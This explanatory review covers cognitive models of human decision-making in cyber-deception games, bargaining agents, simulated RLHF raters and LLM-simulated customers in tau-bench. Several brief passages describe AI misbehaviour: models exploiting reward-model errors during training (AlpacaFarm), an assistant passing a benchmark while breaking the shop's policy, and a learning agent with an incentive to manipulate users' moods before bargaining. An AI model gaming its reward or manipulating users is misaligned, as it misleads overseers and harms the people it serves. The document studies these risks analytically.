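In the model, people stop believing warnings because they remember getting away with ignoring them. Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*, therefore designed a scheme in which the defender sometimes stops bluffing for ten turns. During those turns, every warning is real, and anyone who ignores one loses points. The defender can then start bluffing again with a player who has more reason to believe the warnings.

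A truthful block has a cost, because the defender gives up the bluffs that might have deterred some attacks. The scheme uses one when

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,b\,(1-P) \;<\; \alpha\, r\,(Q_{\text{now}}-Q_{\text{then}})$$

The left side estimates the extra attacks the defender will allow, where $b$ is the length of the block and $P$ is the player's current probability of attacking after a warning. $P$ is estimated from past decisions, with recent ones counting more. The right side estimates the attacks prevented later, where $r$ is the number of turns left after the block and $\alpha$, set to 1/3, allows for the effect wearing off. $Q$ is the success rate of the attacks the player remembers making after warnings, calculated both now and after the losses expected in a truthful block.

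For example, suppose a player attacks after 75% of warnings and has 70 turns left after the next block. Truthful signals in that block would add 10/3 × 0.25, or about 0.8, attacks. If they would lower $Q$ from 0.5 to 0.4, they would prevent 70/3 × 0.1, or about 2.3, later attacks, so the scheme sends truthful signals. For a player who always attacks, truthful signals add no attacks, so the scheme keeps sending them as long as it predicts any benefit.

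The researchers first ran the scheme against 1,000 simulated attackers, and the model predicted that it would reduce attacks and clearly improve the defender's score. They then tested the scheme on 99 people, all of whom began with a truthful block.

### More obedience, but similar losses

People obeyed warnings more often than earlier players had under the original scheme, but less often than the model predicted. The defender's losses hardly fell, because the defender loses one point for each attack on an unmonitored computer and people still made nearly as many of those attacks.

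Players can obey warnings more often while the defender loses more, because a truthful block sends fewer warnings. In a hypothetical run of 30 turns, the chosen computer is unmonitored on 20, and under the original scheme 10 of those 20 carry a bluff. If players attack whenever there is no warning and after 75% of warnings, the defender loses 17.5 points. If half the blocks are instead truthful, and this lowers attacks after a bluff to 60%, the defender loses 16 points per 30 turns in bluffing blocks and 20 in truthful ones. The average loss is 18 points, half a point more than under the original scheme.

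The comparison with earlier players is also imperfect because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the old and new schemes, and the earlier group earned two cents a point while the new group earned one. A small difference in either direction could come from the people or the pay rather than the schemes.

The model was most wrong about the roughly 44% of players who attacked on at least 95% of turns. As its formula implies, the scheme gave them almost only truthful blocks, and they kept attacking even though they now lost points every time they ignored a warning. The paper says that most of these players reported ignoring the warnings, but in its own coding of their answers, almost 23% reported this and about another 10% said that they always attacked.

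A version of the model that pays no attention to warnings attacked on 96% of turns, much like these players. Almost half of the people in the original experiment had also attacked more than 95% of the time, and the earlier fit treated them as optimists who noticed the warnings but remembered their successes. Simple inattention predicts nearly the same behaviour under the original scheme, so the researchers could not have known from the original data which kind of attacker they were designing for. The two explanations predict different behaviour under the new scheme, because truthful warnings should eventually discourage an optimist but have no effect on someone who isn't reading them.

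The model closely matched the behavior of the other 56% of players and the defender's losses against them. But the researchers separated the groups by attack rate, which the model was supposed to predict, so leaving out the most persistent attackers was likely to improve the match. A fairer test would classify players by their first 20 turns and predict the remaining 80.

Cranford and colleagues also proposed a scheme that uses model tracing to choose each message. If the computer is monitored, the defender shows whichever message makes this player more likely to attack, to catch them, which sometimes means sending no warning. If it is unmonitored, the defender shows whichever makes an attack less likely. In simulation, players attacked only 2.7% less than people had under the original scheme, but more of their attacks landed on monitored computers, so the defender lost less. The researchers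 had not tested this scheme on people when they published it. The simulation also favoured it, because the IBL model served both as the attacker and as the defender's guide to what the attacker would do.

### When warnings go missing

Outside the laboratory, people miss some warnings and imagine others. In a 2023 follow-up, *Accounting for Uncertainty in Deceptive Signaling for Cybersecurity*, Cranford, Ou and colleagues simulated this by removing 30% of the scheduled warnings and adding a warning on 10% of the turns that should have had none. They adjusted the bluffing rate so that the expected value of attacking after a visible warning was again zero. This lowered the rate from 56% to 49% for the computer in the earlier example.

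The IBL model predicted that this scheme would reduce attacks compared with a scheme that ignored the uncertainty. The 101 people who played against it attacked even less often than predicted. An IBL model that attacks without a warning and loses becomes less likely to attack without one again. People unexpectedly continued to attack when no warning appeared, but became more cautious when one did.

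The instructions had said that a message without a warning was always truthful. The researchers suggest that players treated these losses as mistakes, perhaps thinking they had missed a warning, and remembered them as losses after a warning. They added this memory error to the model, along with extra rehearsal of surprising events, and chose the settings that best fitted the data. They also made 23% of the simulated attackers ignore warnings, based on the earlier survey. The revised model matched people well, but the researchers had again seen the results before revising it.

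It isn't clear how much the new scheme helped the defender. The comparison group was earlier players who had seen every warning, so the drop in attacks could come from the missing and false warnings as much as from the adjusted bluffing rate. The paper reports "lower" defender utility, which would ordinarily mean larger losses, but elsewhere it uses the same phrase for the result of fewer attacks. In the last two rounds, the defender's scores were about the same under both schemes.

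### Five models of the same attackers

None of these experiments shows whether the defender's designers needed a theory of memory. *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms* (Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues) compared IBL with four simpler models in a different game. Over 50 rounds, 304 people chose which of five computers to attack, knowing that some were decoys. One defender always used the same decoys, another drew them at random from fixed probabilities, and a third learned from the results of earlier rounds. People averaged 612 points against the first, 248 against the second and 173 against the third.

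The simplest model repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. Two others usually pick the computer with the best average so far but sometimes explore at random. The fourth is a modified form of Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible success rates for each computer, draws one at random from each range, and attacks the computer with the highest expected points based on those draws. The researchers measured how closely each model matched people in how often it switched computers and how often it chose the best one.

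Thompson sampling and IBL were the closest to the human data overall. IBL did better on most measures against the unchanging defender, Thompson sampling did better against the random one, and they were nearly tied against the learning one. IBL had an advantage because the researchers tuned its settings to the human data separately for each defender. The best decay rate was 0.1 for the learning defender, 0.5 for the random one and 1.2 for the unchanging one, so someone designing a fourth defender wouldn't know which rate to use.

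IBL's advantage is clearer in the scores against the learning defender. Simulated attackers using IBL averaged 199 points, reasonably close to people's 173, while those using Thompson sampling averaged 332. The other three models scored between 265 and 304. Attackers using Thompson sampling switched computers about as often as people but were much better at avoiding decoys. A designer who tested the learning defender against them would have seriously underestimated how well it works against people.

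With enough data, a model that learns its own way of weighing memories can predict choices better than IBL. In *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*, Chen, Chirra and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on half of a large set of decisions from the Insider Attack Game. Given each player's history, the networks matched people's choices in the other half more closely than IBL did. This helps a defender when the scheme is familiar, but the designer of a new scheme has no recorded decisions to train on.

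### Defenders that predict people as they play

In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020) had people attack a defender that used a cognitive model to predict their choices. In each of 50 games, the attacker chose one of four strategies and the defender chose one of four responses. A correct prediction helped the defender choose the best response, which could make a large difference. Against one of the attacks, for example, the best response gave the attacker a 15% chance of success and the worst gave a 90% chance.

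Their model used ACT-R's utility learning instead of IBL. After each game it updates the value $U$ of the strategy the attacker used:

$$U \leftarrow U + \alpha\,(R - U)$$

$R$ is the result and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, a strategy's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 after a win or falls to 0.4 after a loss. The defender traced each player's actual choices and prepared for the strategy the model predicted the player would use next. A second version also adjusted the learning rate for each player.

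The researchers assigned 40 people to attack each of four defenders: these two model-based ones, one with a fixed strategy, and one that mixed its responses at random in the proportions game theory recommends. They measured how often each defender chose the best response to the attack it faced. The random defender did so roughly 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance. The first model-based defender did about 7 percentage points better than chance, the personalised one about 5 points better, and the fixed one worse than chance. Unlike the adaptive warnings, the model-based defenders clearly gained from using a cognitive model on live opponents, but the gain was modest. Earlier simulations had suggested that such defenders could stop 10–50% more attacks than defenders based on game theory. That is a different measure, but the simulations had also assumed that attackers would not adapt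 to being predicted.

Real attackers seem to have done so. The models predicted people's choices better when they played against the fixed or random defenders than against the personalised one. In the last 20 games against the personalised defender, the model predicted at least 40% of choices for only 10 of the 40 players. For five players, it was right no more than 10% of the time. The researchers believe these five had worked out what the model would predict and did the opposite. They may be right, but if all 40 players had chosen at random, the model would have done that badly on about four of them by chance.

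A second experiment tested whether the defender would do better by hiding its abilities. The defender played a fixed or random strategy for 30 games, then used the personalised model for the last 20. In those 20 games it chose the best response significantly more often than a defender that had used the model from the start. After 30 games against the fixed strategy, 32 of 40 players were at least 40% predictable. But the fixed strategy had done worse than chance during those 30 games, so waiting is worthwhile only if the later games matter more.

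## Simulated people as a source of feedback

The designers of the security games used simulated attackers to test defences they had already written. A simulated person can also train an AI system directly, by responding to thousands of its attempts. In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) trained agents this way in a bargaining game that psychologists use to study fairness.

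### Learning what a responder will accept

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. The two divide the money as proposed if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive amount, but people often reject offers below 30%. Human proposers tend to offer about half, which responders almost always accept.

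The simulated responder is a process model of this one decision and not a full cognitive architecture. Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz (2020), in *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*, assume that people compare an offer with the amount they expected, and accept if the difference looks like a gain. People are unsure what to expect, so the responder imagines $s$ possible differences and averages them. If $u$ is the difference in utility and $p$ its probability, the responder imagines each difference with a probability proportional to

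$$p(u)\,|u|\sqrt{\frac{1+|u|\sqrt{s}}{|u|\sqrt{s}}}$$

Large gains and losses therefore come to mind more often than they should. The average corrects for this by giving them less weight, but with a single sample there is nothing to average, so the responder accepts whenever the imagined difference is a gain. The 2020 paper assumes a single sample in most of its simulations.

Suppose the responder is offered 4 units out of 10 and is equally likely to have expected 3 or 6. If utility equals money, the offer is either a gain of 1 or a loss of 2. The formula gives the loss a 63% chance of coming to mind, so the responder accepts 37% of the time. The model represents a bad mood as stronger aversion to losses. If a bad mood doubled the weight of the loss, acceptance would fall to 24%, and if a good mood halved it, acceptance would rise to 50%.

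The evidence for this responder is mixed. In one comparison, other researchers had led people to expect average offers of about 4 or 7 euros, and the model's acceptance rates had a perfect rank correlation with people's in all four conditions. But any model that accepts larger offers more often would have scored the same. A comparison under time pressure is more informative. People who had 10 seconds to decide accepted every offer above 45% of the total, and people who had 100 seconds accepted every offer above 15%. The model's thresholds were 45% with one sample and 22% with 100 samples.

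The agents that made the offers used Thompson sampling, the method that modelled attackers in the decoy game. An agent could offer any multiple of 10%. For each offer, it drew an acceptance rate from a $\text{Beta}(S+1, F+1)$ distribution, where $S$ and $F$ count past acceptances and rejections, and multiplied this rate by the utility of the money it would keep. It then made the offer with the highest product. These distributions were wide at first, so the agent tried many offers, and they narrowed as it gained experience.

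Ten agents each made 10,000 offers to a responder in a neutral mood and settled on an even split. In further simulations of 100,000 offers, agents settled on 60% when the responder was in a negative mood and 40% when it was in a positive one.

These offers follow from the acceptance rates. With 10 units and linear utility, an agent that offers 4 keeps 6, and one that offers 5 keeps 5. Offering 4 is therefore better when

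$$6\,P_4 > 5\,P_5, \quad\text{or}\quad P_4 > \tfrac{5}{6}P_5$$

where $P_4$ and $P_5$ are the chances that the responder accepts each offer. If the responder always accepts 5, the agent should offer 4 as soon as the responder accepts it more than 83% of the time. With the curved utility function from the 2020 paper, $x^{0.85}$, the threshold is 86%.

Nothing in the algorithm represents fairness. The agent learns how little it can offer and still be accepted, which was an even split with the neutral responder. In the time-pressure simulation, the responder with 100 samples accepted everything above 22%, so an agent facing it would have no reason to offer more than 30%. An agent facing the real people who had 100 seconds could have offered 20%.

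The agents did not learn to read emotions either. Each faced a responder in a single mood, and the algorithm received no information about mood. In a workshop version of *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2023) describe emotions as implicit feedback, but the agents learned only from acceptances and rejections. If an assistant could recognise moods, the same learning rule would teach it to offer cheerful people less. If it could also influence moods, it would have an incentive to cheer people up before bargaining.

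The 60% offer also depends on an untested feature of the simulated responder. Offering 6 beats offering 5 only if the responder rejects an even split about a fifth of the time or more. The experiments that Nobandegani and colleagues cite found that bad moods make people reject *low* offers more often, which doesn't imply that they reject even splits. The paper doesn't report testing the trained agents on people, so it doesn't show whether people in a bad mood would need 60%, or whether anyone would consider the agents fair.

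### Training before the first real user

A simulated person can help train a system even if it is not accurate enough to train a finished one. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proposes using cognitive models only for initial training. A system that learns by trial and error performs badly with its first users because it has no experience. Practice with simulated users gives it a reasonable starting point, and it can then keep learning from real users.

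Their first example is an app that can send a limited number of exercise reminders. The researchers had extensive records of people's runs, but these did not show the circumstances in which people chose not to run, or how reminders affected them. They filled these gaps with a simulated runner that combined the records with psychological theories of memory and decision-making. After the app was trained on the simulated runner, its reminders were more effective than those from versions that ignored the user's situation, although user studies were still under way when the paper appeared.

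The second example is a driving assistant that should help drivers stay in their lane only when something distracts them. The researchers planned to train it on an ACT-R model of a driver, then test both the model and the assistant with people in a driving simulator.

Zhang and colleagues point out that cognitive models usually simulate an average person, and that an agent trained on such a model inherits its errors. Further learning can correct some of these errors, but they still affect the first real users. They also warn that the model may need extra assumptions when the agent changes how users think or behave. For example, if a simulated runner never tires of reminders, the app can't learn from it that reminders lose their effect.

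Cognitive models can also supplement existing human data. The workshop paper on the Ultimatum Game describes work by Trafton and colleagues, who used an extension of ACT-R to generate training data for a neural network. In a supervisory control task, the network predicted people's actions better than a classifier trained only on the limited human data. The same paper describes agents that learned to play the cooperative card game Hanabi with a simulated partner and then coordinated well with real people. The bargaining agents lack this kind of test with real people. However, the simulated Hanabi partner was built by imitating recorded play, not from a theory of memory.

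*On Interactive Machine Learning and the Potential of Cognitive Feedback* (2020) suggests using a cognitive model less directly, to supply feedback that developers would otherwise have to get from surveys or bodily measurements. Scheuerman (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Modeled Cognitive Feedback to Calibrate Uncertainty for Interactive Learning*. When the patterns in its data changed over time, a program that estimates its own uncertainty did better with features from a cognitive model than without them.

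### Simulated raters and the rationality parameter

Much of the feedback used to train language models comes from people who compare two answers and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to earn high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers train simulated robots in a similar way, by having people compare short clips of the robots' movements.

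To simulate a rater, researchers usually assume that each answer has a true reward $r$ and that the rater prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the rater picks the better answer. The table shows how often the rater would pick the better answer for three differences in reward.

| Rationality $\beta$ | Difference of 0.5 | Difference of 1 | Difference of 3 |
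|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Only the product of $\beta$ and the difference in reward affects the choice. A careless rater who sees a large difference can make the same choices as a careful rater who sees a small one, so researchers can't tell from comparisons alone how rational a rater is. They need extra information, such as a task in which they already know the reward.

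A rater of this kind is a rational agent with random error. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, added other kinds of error to a set of simulated teachers, which compare clips of behaviour to train robot-learning algorithms. One teacher reverses 10% of its choices at random, however obvious the better clip is. Another gives more weight to the end of a clip. A third skips comparisons in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour, and a fourth calls two clips equal when their rewards are similar.

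Only the short-sighted teacher forgets. It multiplies the weight of each moment by 0.9 for every step between that moment and the end of the clip, so a moment 99 steps before the end keeps about 0.003% of its weight. An ACT-R rater would remember more of the beginning, because its memory traces fade much more slowly after the first few steps. None of these teachers remembers earlier comparisons, so they treat the thousandth clip the same way as the first, regardless of what the previous clips showed.

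Two leading algorithms learned fairly efficiently from simulated teachers that gave correct answers, but often performed poorly when teachers could choose the wrong clip. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, teachers that skipped comparisons or declared ties were more useful than a perfect teacher that always picked a winner. Lee and colleagues tested each kind of error separately and acknowledge that real people may not match any single one.

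*Preference Transformer* (2023) compares scripted teachers of this sort with real ones. Some algorithms performed better with scripted teachers than with people, even on easy tasks such as walking. The paper concludes that tests with scripted teachers can mislead researchers about how well an algorithm will learn from people.

### What happens when the model of the rater is wrong

An algorithm that learns from a rater also has to make assumptions about how the rater makes mistakes. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found that overestimating the rater's rationality does more harm than underestimating it.

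Suppose answer A is better than B by one unit, but a learner considers it equally likely that B is better by one unit. If the rater then chooses B by mistake, a learner that assumes a rationality of 1 gives B a 73% chance of being better, and one that assumes 5 gives it a 99.3% chance. Later choices can correct the error, but the learners in these experiments received only five pieces of feedback. Underestimating rationality is safer because, if the rater makes no mistakes, the true reward is still among the best explanations of the choices, and the learner is only less confident than it could be.

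Underestimating people's rationality can still cause problems when the learner decides what to ask. In one simulation, people were careful when comparing two routes but poor at demonstrating a route. A learner that assumed equal rationality for both tasks chose its questions badly because it underestimated how much it could learn from comparisons.

Ghosal and colleagues estimated simulated people's rationality from their feedback on tasks with known rewards, then used the estimate to infer unknown rewards on small maps with coloured squares. This worked better than assuming a rationality of 1 for people who were noisy, were short-sighted, or judged a route mainly by its best moment. It did not help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. The best-fitting value for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so an estimate from one task did not transfer well to the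 next. Even when estimating rationality helped, a learner given the exact bias often did much better.

The researchers also ran a study with seven people. Estimating rationality improved learning from demonstrations, which slippery controls had made difficult. It made little difference to learning from comparisons, because people answered nearly all of them correctly. The results support measuring rationality separately for each kind of feedback, but they come from seven people moving around a grid, so they provide little evidence about raters who compare medical advice.

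### Cognitive biases in preference data

A single rationality value treats errors as random, so it cannot correct errors that most raters make in the same direction. Suppose three out of four raters prefer a wrong answer because of the same bias. The reward model fits their choices best when it scores the wrong answer higher by

$$r_{\text{wrong}}-r_{\text{right}} = \frac{\ln 3}{\beta} \approx \frac{1.1}{\beta}$$

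Changing $\beta$ changes the size of the gap, but the wrong answer always wins.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, therefore set a separate value for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability $D$ that a bias influenced the chosen answer, and the rationality becomes

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

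where $\theta$ is the threshold at which trust falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With illustrative values of $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a rationality of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. Three biased choices then have a combined weight of about 0.14, so one unbiased choice outweighs them.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to elicit cognitive biases. In the larger dataset, they labelled the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. The original language model answered 42.4% of questions correctly. Training with a fixed rationality of 1 lowered this to 1.8%, while training with adjusted rationality raised it to 67.6%. With five biased labels for every correct one, the adjusted method still reached 53.5%.

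The improvement depended heavily on how accurately the judge recognised bias. For 21 types of bias, the judge identified the more biased answer over 85% of the time, and training with its estimates raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points compared with fixed rationality. For the four types on which the judge was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Before training, the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to detect and reverse judgments that were systematically backwards.

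These results do not show how well the method works with real raters. The researchers constructed the biased labels themselves, and every comparison paired a correct answer with one that showed a known bias. The correct answers may also have come more from the judge than from the labels, since most of the labels were wrong. The paper compares the method with fixed and random rationality values, but not with training on the judge's choices alone, which would show whether the human feedback adds anything.

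Designers must also decide when a system should overrule the people it learns from. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and limit their method to biases that psychologists have studied extensively. The case for overruling a rater is strong in a probability puzzle, but weaker when the rater prefers a short answer that a judge considers careless.

### Simulated and human ratings of the same robots

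In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) compared simulated raters with real ones. Eight people watched clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both, and rated each clip on a scale of their own choosing. The simulated rater sorted clips into categories by the task's official score.

People differed far more than the simulation assumed. They used between 4 and 12 rating categories and often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores. Even so, robots trained on human ratings performed only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ones. The method learns the order of the ratings and does not require the categories to mean the same thing to everyone. The researchers' analysis shows it can recover the correct order from noisy ratings if better clips get higher ratings on average. It would fail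 if a bias made people rate worse clips higher.

The small gap is encouraging, but the test favoured the simulated rater. Kharyal and colleagues measured success by the official score, the same score the simulated rater had used. If a participant liked smoother movements that the score did not reward, that preference would count as an error. The participants also received instructions on which behaviour was better, and six of the eight listed AI, machine learning or reinforcement learning as their field. To test whether human ratings produce more satisfying robots, researchers would also have to ask people to rate the trained robots.

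Too few studies use real raters. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of work published from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed preference-learning methods on anyone but themselves.

### Language models as raters

Robot raters can use an official score, but no such score exists for answers to open questions. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues replaced paid raters with the language models of the time. They used 13 combinations of model and prompt to imitate differences between people, and reversed a quarter of the choices at random during training to imitate inconsistency. Without the reversals, the simulated raters agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

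Simulated feedback ranked methods in nearly the same order as human feedback, with a rank correlation of 0.98 across 11 language models. The simulation also reproduced a common failure in which training improves a model at first and then makes it worse, because the model increasingly exploits errors in the reward model. Feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt matched human judgments about as well, but it was too consistent to reproduce this failure and wrongly implied that developers could keep training for longer.

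But the simulation that behaved more like people produced an assistant that people liked less. People preferred the assistant trained on feedback from the 13 noisy raters to a reference model 43% of the time, slightly less than before the training (44%). The assistant trained on feedback from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50% of comparisons, and one trained on human feedback won 55%. Random reversals make it harder to learn which answer is better. If a rater would choose the better answer 90% of the time, reversing a quarter of the choices lowers that to 70%. The noise helps researchers predict how well a training method will work with real raters, but it is a drawback when training an assistant for release.

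Newer simulators can rate an assistant during a conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), for example, has language models play users and rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and checks those ratings against ground-truth data.

### What a rater with a memory would need

Non-exhaustive literature searches found no study in which an ACT-R or IBL model rates a language model's answers. *Modeling Human Behavior Part II* (2022), a survey of cognitive approaches, mentions models of phone swiping, driving, flying and cyberattacks. Chi and colleagues' COGENT system simulates software users, but its published tests concern the users' actions and internal states.

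An IBL rater would make different errors from the simulated raters above. Suppose a rater's experience of confident and cautious answers matches the user's experience of advice and working alone in the earlier example. The rater would value the confident answer at 6.80 if the one failure is an older memory and at 5.47 if it has just happened, and would value the cautious answer at 6 in both cases. With a rationality of 1, the rater would prefer the confident answer 69% of the time in the first case and 37% in the second, even though the pair of answers is the same in both.

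In an equal mix of these choices, 53% would favor the confident answer, so a reward model trained on them would learn only a slight preference for confidence. Lowering the rationality parameter could explain the inconsistency, but the model still couldn't predict when the preference would change.

To build such a rater, researchers would have to describe each answer by features that people notice and remember, such as its length, confidence and whether it contains an obvious error. They would also need a measure of similarity between answers and IBL's usual settings for decay and mismatch. A language model could extract the features, and the memory equations could then predict the choice. Chi and colleagues make a similar suggestion for COGENT, where specialised models could replace some of the parts that now run on a language model.

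The harder problem is deciding what outcome the model should store. A user who follows bad travel advice misses a train and remembers it, but a paid rater may never find out whether an answer was right. The rater might instead remember whether a supervisor agreed with the choice, or how long the answer took to read, and the simulated rater will differ depending on which of these the model stores.

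Researchers would also need each person's ratings in order, with times, to use model tracing and then predict later choices. A direct test would have people compare the same kind of answers before and after a confident answer disappoints them. An IBL rater would temporarily shift towards preferring cautious answers, while a rater with fixed rewards and fixed rationality would not.

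## Language models playing customers in assistant benchmarks

A cognitive model can predict whether someone will take a piece of advice, but it can't write the message asking for that advice. To test conversational assistants, developers usually have a large language model play the person (an LLM-simulated user). The best-studied example is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra.

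### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes an online shop with 115 test tasks and an airline with 50. In each task, the language model playing the customer gets a private instruction. One instruction casts the model as Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and very brief.

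The assistant sees none of this. It has a policy document, tools for looking up and changing the shop's records, and whatever the customer tells it. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the assistant has to work out both savings, report them and process only the return. When the customer ends the conversation, a program passes the assistant only if the database matches the single correct final state and the assistant's replies contain both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64.

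This scoring is fast and objective, but preparing for it was slow because Yao and colleagues had to rewrite each instruction until it allowed only one outcome. An assistant can still pass while breaking the rules, for example by processing the return before the customer has confirmed it.

The simulated customer words things differently each time, so developers can repeat a task to see how consistent an assistant is. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the probability that all of $k$ attempts succeed. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is

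$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. An assistant that succeeds in six of eight attempts scores 75% for one attempt but only 21% for four.

### The case for a language model as the customer

Earlier benchmarks of this kind used recorded conversations, simulated customers that followed hand-written rules, or paid participants. A language model can respond to unanticipated questions in ordinary sentences, and can do so thousands of times from the same instruction. ACT-R and IBL models would need a language model to read the assistant's messages and word the replies. COGENT is one way to combine a cognitive model with a language model.

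A developer can learn about real customers from the benchmark only if the simulated ones behave like them. Yao and colleagues called their simulated customers realistic but did not compare them with people.

### 451 people in the customer's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared human and simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which produced 495 conversations. Each participant read the customer's instruction, chatted with an assistant running on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. The same assistant also served 31 simulated customers, of which 27 were general-purpose language models and four were models trained specifically to imitate people.

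To summarise the differences, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them describe behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), disclosure of information ($D_2$), clarification ($D_3$) and reaction to errors ($D_4$). Each of these averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages that contain "please" or "thanks". If a simulator's value for one count is $M$ and the human value is $H$, the score for that count is

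$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

so a simulator that does something twice as often as people, or half as often, scores 67.

The fifth part is outcome calibration. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the gap at each level between the assistant's success rate with simulated customers and with people, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE). The sixth part is agreement on ratings. A language model answers the survey about a conversation, and the researchers take the mean absolute error (MAE) between its answers and the person's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole index is

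$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+100(1-\text{MAE})\big)$$

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave 92.7.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 32.6 |
| Disclosure of information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 71.9 |
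| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 46.6 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 44.9 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.1 |
| Agreement on ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **59.2** |

A simulator can do very well on one part of the score and badly on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration error was the same as the error between human groups (0.081), but its conversations were so unlike theirs that it scored only 60.3 overall. Developers who want a realistic success rate would choose a different simulator from developers who want realistic conversations.

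### How simulated customers differ from people

People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite words in 49% of its messages, about three times as often as people did.

Simulated customers also tended to disclose more at once. In a task about returning an air purifier, the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences and added that it couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. UserLM-8B, a model trained on the human side of conversations, gave 4.8 identifiers, such as names and order numbers, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

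In clarification, GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even when its instruction was clear. UserLM-8B expressed it in only 3.0%, below the human rate, and used words of certainty about ten times as often as people did.

When something went wrong, people were more likely than simulated customers to complain and less likely to try another approach. In one airline task, the assistant brought up the wrong booking. The participant replied "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages, compared with 8.4% for people. Zhou and colleagues caution that they counted these reactions by matching words in every message, whether or not the assistant had just made an error. A simulator can therefore score highly for reacting to errors if it complains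 and changes course about as often as people do, even if it does so at the wrong moments.

### Easier tasks and kinder ratings

The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A customer who supplies everything at the start leaves the assistant fewer questions to ask, and one who stays cooperative after an error gives it another chance. The assistant completed fewer tasks with the four specialised models than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the instructions rather than to realism.

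GPT-5.1 also rated the assistant higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the task had succeeded.

The benchmark's pass/fail results agreed poorly with both. Participants considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench failed, and a failure or only a partial success in a third of those it passed. Some satisfied participants may have overlooked a wrong change to the database, which a real customer would discover later, for example when the wrong parcel arrived. Others may have accepted a reasonable solution that differed from the one the benchmark expected. Later audits also found faulty tasks and scoring in this version of τ-bench, so neither the participants' judgments nor the benchmark's results are a perfect standard.

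### Better assistants are not reliably better customers

Among OpenAI's models, those that rank higher as assistants also tended to be better simulators, but this didn't hold in other families. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2.

The most likely explanation is the training that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers train models to be clear, complete and agreeable, and a realistic customer is often none of these. Greater capability can make a model better at following instructions for playing a customer, while more assistant training makes it sound less like a real customer, who has no such instructions.

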